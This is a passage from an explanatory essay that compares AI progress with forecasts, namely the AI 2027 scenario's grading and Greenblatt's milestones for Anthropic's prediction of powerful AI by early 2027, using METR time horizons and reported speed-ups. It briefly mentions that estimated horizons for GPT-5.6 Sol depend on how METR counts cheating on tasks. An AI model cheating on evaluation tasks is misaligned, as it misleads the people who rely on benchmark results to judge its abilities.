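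Public awareness of AI was the largest miss in August, judging by the survey the authors had chosen. They suspected the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. Awareness should probably not count at all in a timeline forecast, because a company can automate its coding whether or not the public is paying attention.

Valuation is a noisy measure too. Within a few months of the February grading, Lifland thought valuation had gone from a pace of 0.44 to about on trend, because the leading companies were worth close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April 2026.

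Even so, the method has an advantage over comparing each release with whichever curve someone finds convenient. The authors wrote their predictions before the results were known and published a spreadsheet of their grades, so readers can disagree with particular scores. The predictions also covered money, computing power and several kinds of capability. When METR ran out of long tasks, the time horizon became much less useful, but revenue did not. A forecaster who records in advance which measures will count, and how to average them, would keep this advantage and give up most of the freedom to choose afterward, which makes the overall pace hard to interpret.

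### On schedule before the hard part

A pace near 1 would still be weak evidence for the ending of *AI 2027*. A commenter on Second Thoughts described the scenario as two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap as AI takes over its own development. Someone who thinks the leap is impossible could expect nearly the same 2025 as the scenario describes, so a good match that year does little to show which view is right. The blog's own author also said that the two views make similar predictions until very capable AI exists. Lifland expected useful evidence before then, but thought people would need care to recognise it.

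The time horizon should be one of the first measures to show the difference. According to the AI Futures Project, a central path at the story's speed has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview's was 3.1 hours in April. Reaching 120 hours by the end of December would take 5.3 doublings, or one about every seven weeks. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would be only about 14 hours by then. A measure that was on schedule at the end of 2025 could therefore be far behind a year later while still growing at the same rate, because progress in the story accelerates.

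But the group's newer model, also adjusted to match the story's speed, gives a horizon of about a year for the same date. That is 17 times the old calculation's three weeks, or four more doublings. A story fixes the dates of events but not the benchmark scores, so its authors still have to choose a curve. A model with a three-week horizon in December would be exactly on schedule by the old calculation and well behind by the new one. The authors doubted that anyone could know with high confidence by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

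### Anthropic's claim about early 2027

Anthropic made an even more aggressive prediction in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House. It expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Anthropic gave no intermediate predictions for 2026, so Greenblatt supplied some. He took powerful AI to mean AI that could run AI research almost without people, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company in most relevant fields, and do the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false.

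He built the path from *AI 2027*, in which AI reaches this level in about September 2027. He thought the world in October 2025 had reached the story's June 2025, so 27 months of the story remained, and Anthropic's date left only 17 months for them. Progress would have to be about 1.6 times as fast as in the story, but so far it had been slower. He adjusted the individual steps by judgement, assuming smooth progress instead of one large breakthrough.

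| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually complete tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually complete two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually complete tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research and development |
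| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. He expected the end of 2026 to look roughly like March in the table. In a comment under *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* on LessWrong, he said that Anthropic's path needed doubling times of less than a month, while he expected about 5.5 months. For example, the path goes from one-day tasks in March to two-week tasks in June, which takes 3.3 doublings in three months.

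Another reader there tried to check the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that a pattern will continue from how long it has lasted. After six years on METR's trend, the rule gives a 7/8 chance of a seventh year and then an 8/9 chance of an eighth, or 7/9 for both. That leaves a 22% chance of a break, and the reader took half of that, 11%, as the chance of a break upward and an upper limit on Anthropic's chances. But the calculation treats the trend as unbroken, although horizons had already been growing faster since 2024.

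Greenblatt also wrote that if the June signs appeared, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% and expect full automation of AI research around mid-2029. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later.

The March sign came roughly on time. Greenblatt halves METR's 50% horizons to estimate horizons for work inside AI companies, which gives six hours for Opus 4.6 in February and almost nine for Mythos Preview in April, close to a working day. The June sign of two weeks, or 80 hours, can't be checked this way because the halved estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from under 6 hours to over 135, depending on how METR counts cheating.

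Anthropic's employees reported speed-ups of 4x in April and about 12x in METR's November report, both ahead of Greenblatt's path. But the employees were judging their own productivity, and METR's experiment with outside developers had found far smaller effects. Naam's estimate for OpenAI's own research tasks is also very far from the September sign.

The share of code that AI writes wouldn't settle the matter either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Greenblatt thought this hadn't happened, but he also considered the share of code a poor measure. When AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, employees reported being only 20 to 40% faster. He worried in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the company would be slow to admit a missed prediction about powerful AI too.

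If Anthropic's prediction fails, that should reduce people's trust in its forecasts less than the headline suggests. Greenblatt reads the prediction as a probability of about 50%, and he gave a 94% chance that it would fail. A failure would therefore favour his forecast over Anthropic's by only 1.9 to 1, while a success would favour Anthropic's by more than 8 to 1. Anthropic's wording also varied, and in its formal submission it said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". If that meant 25%, a failure would favour Greenblatt's forecast by only 1.25 to 1.
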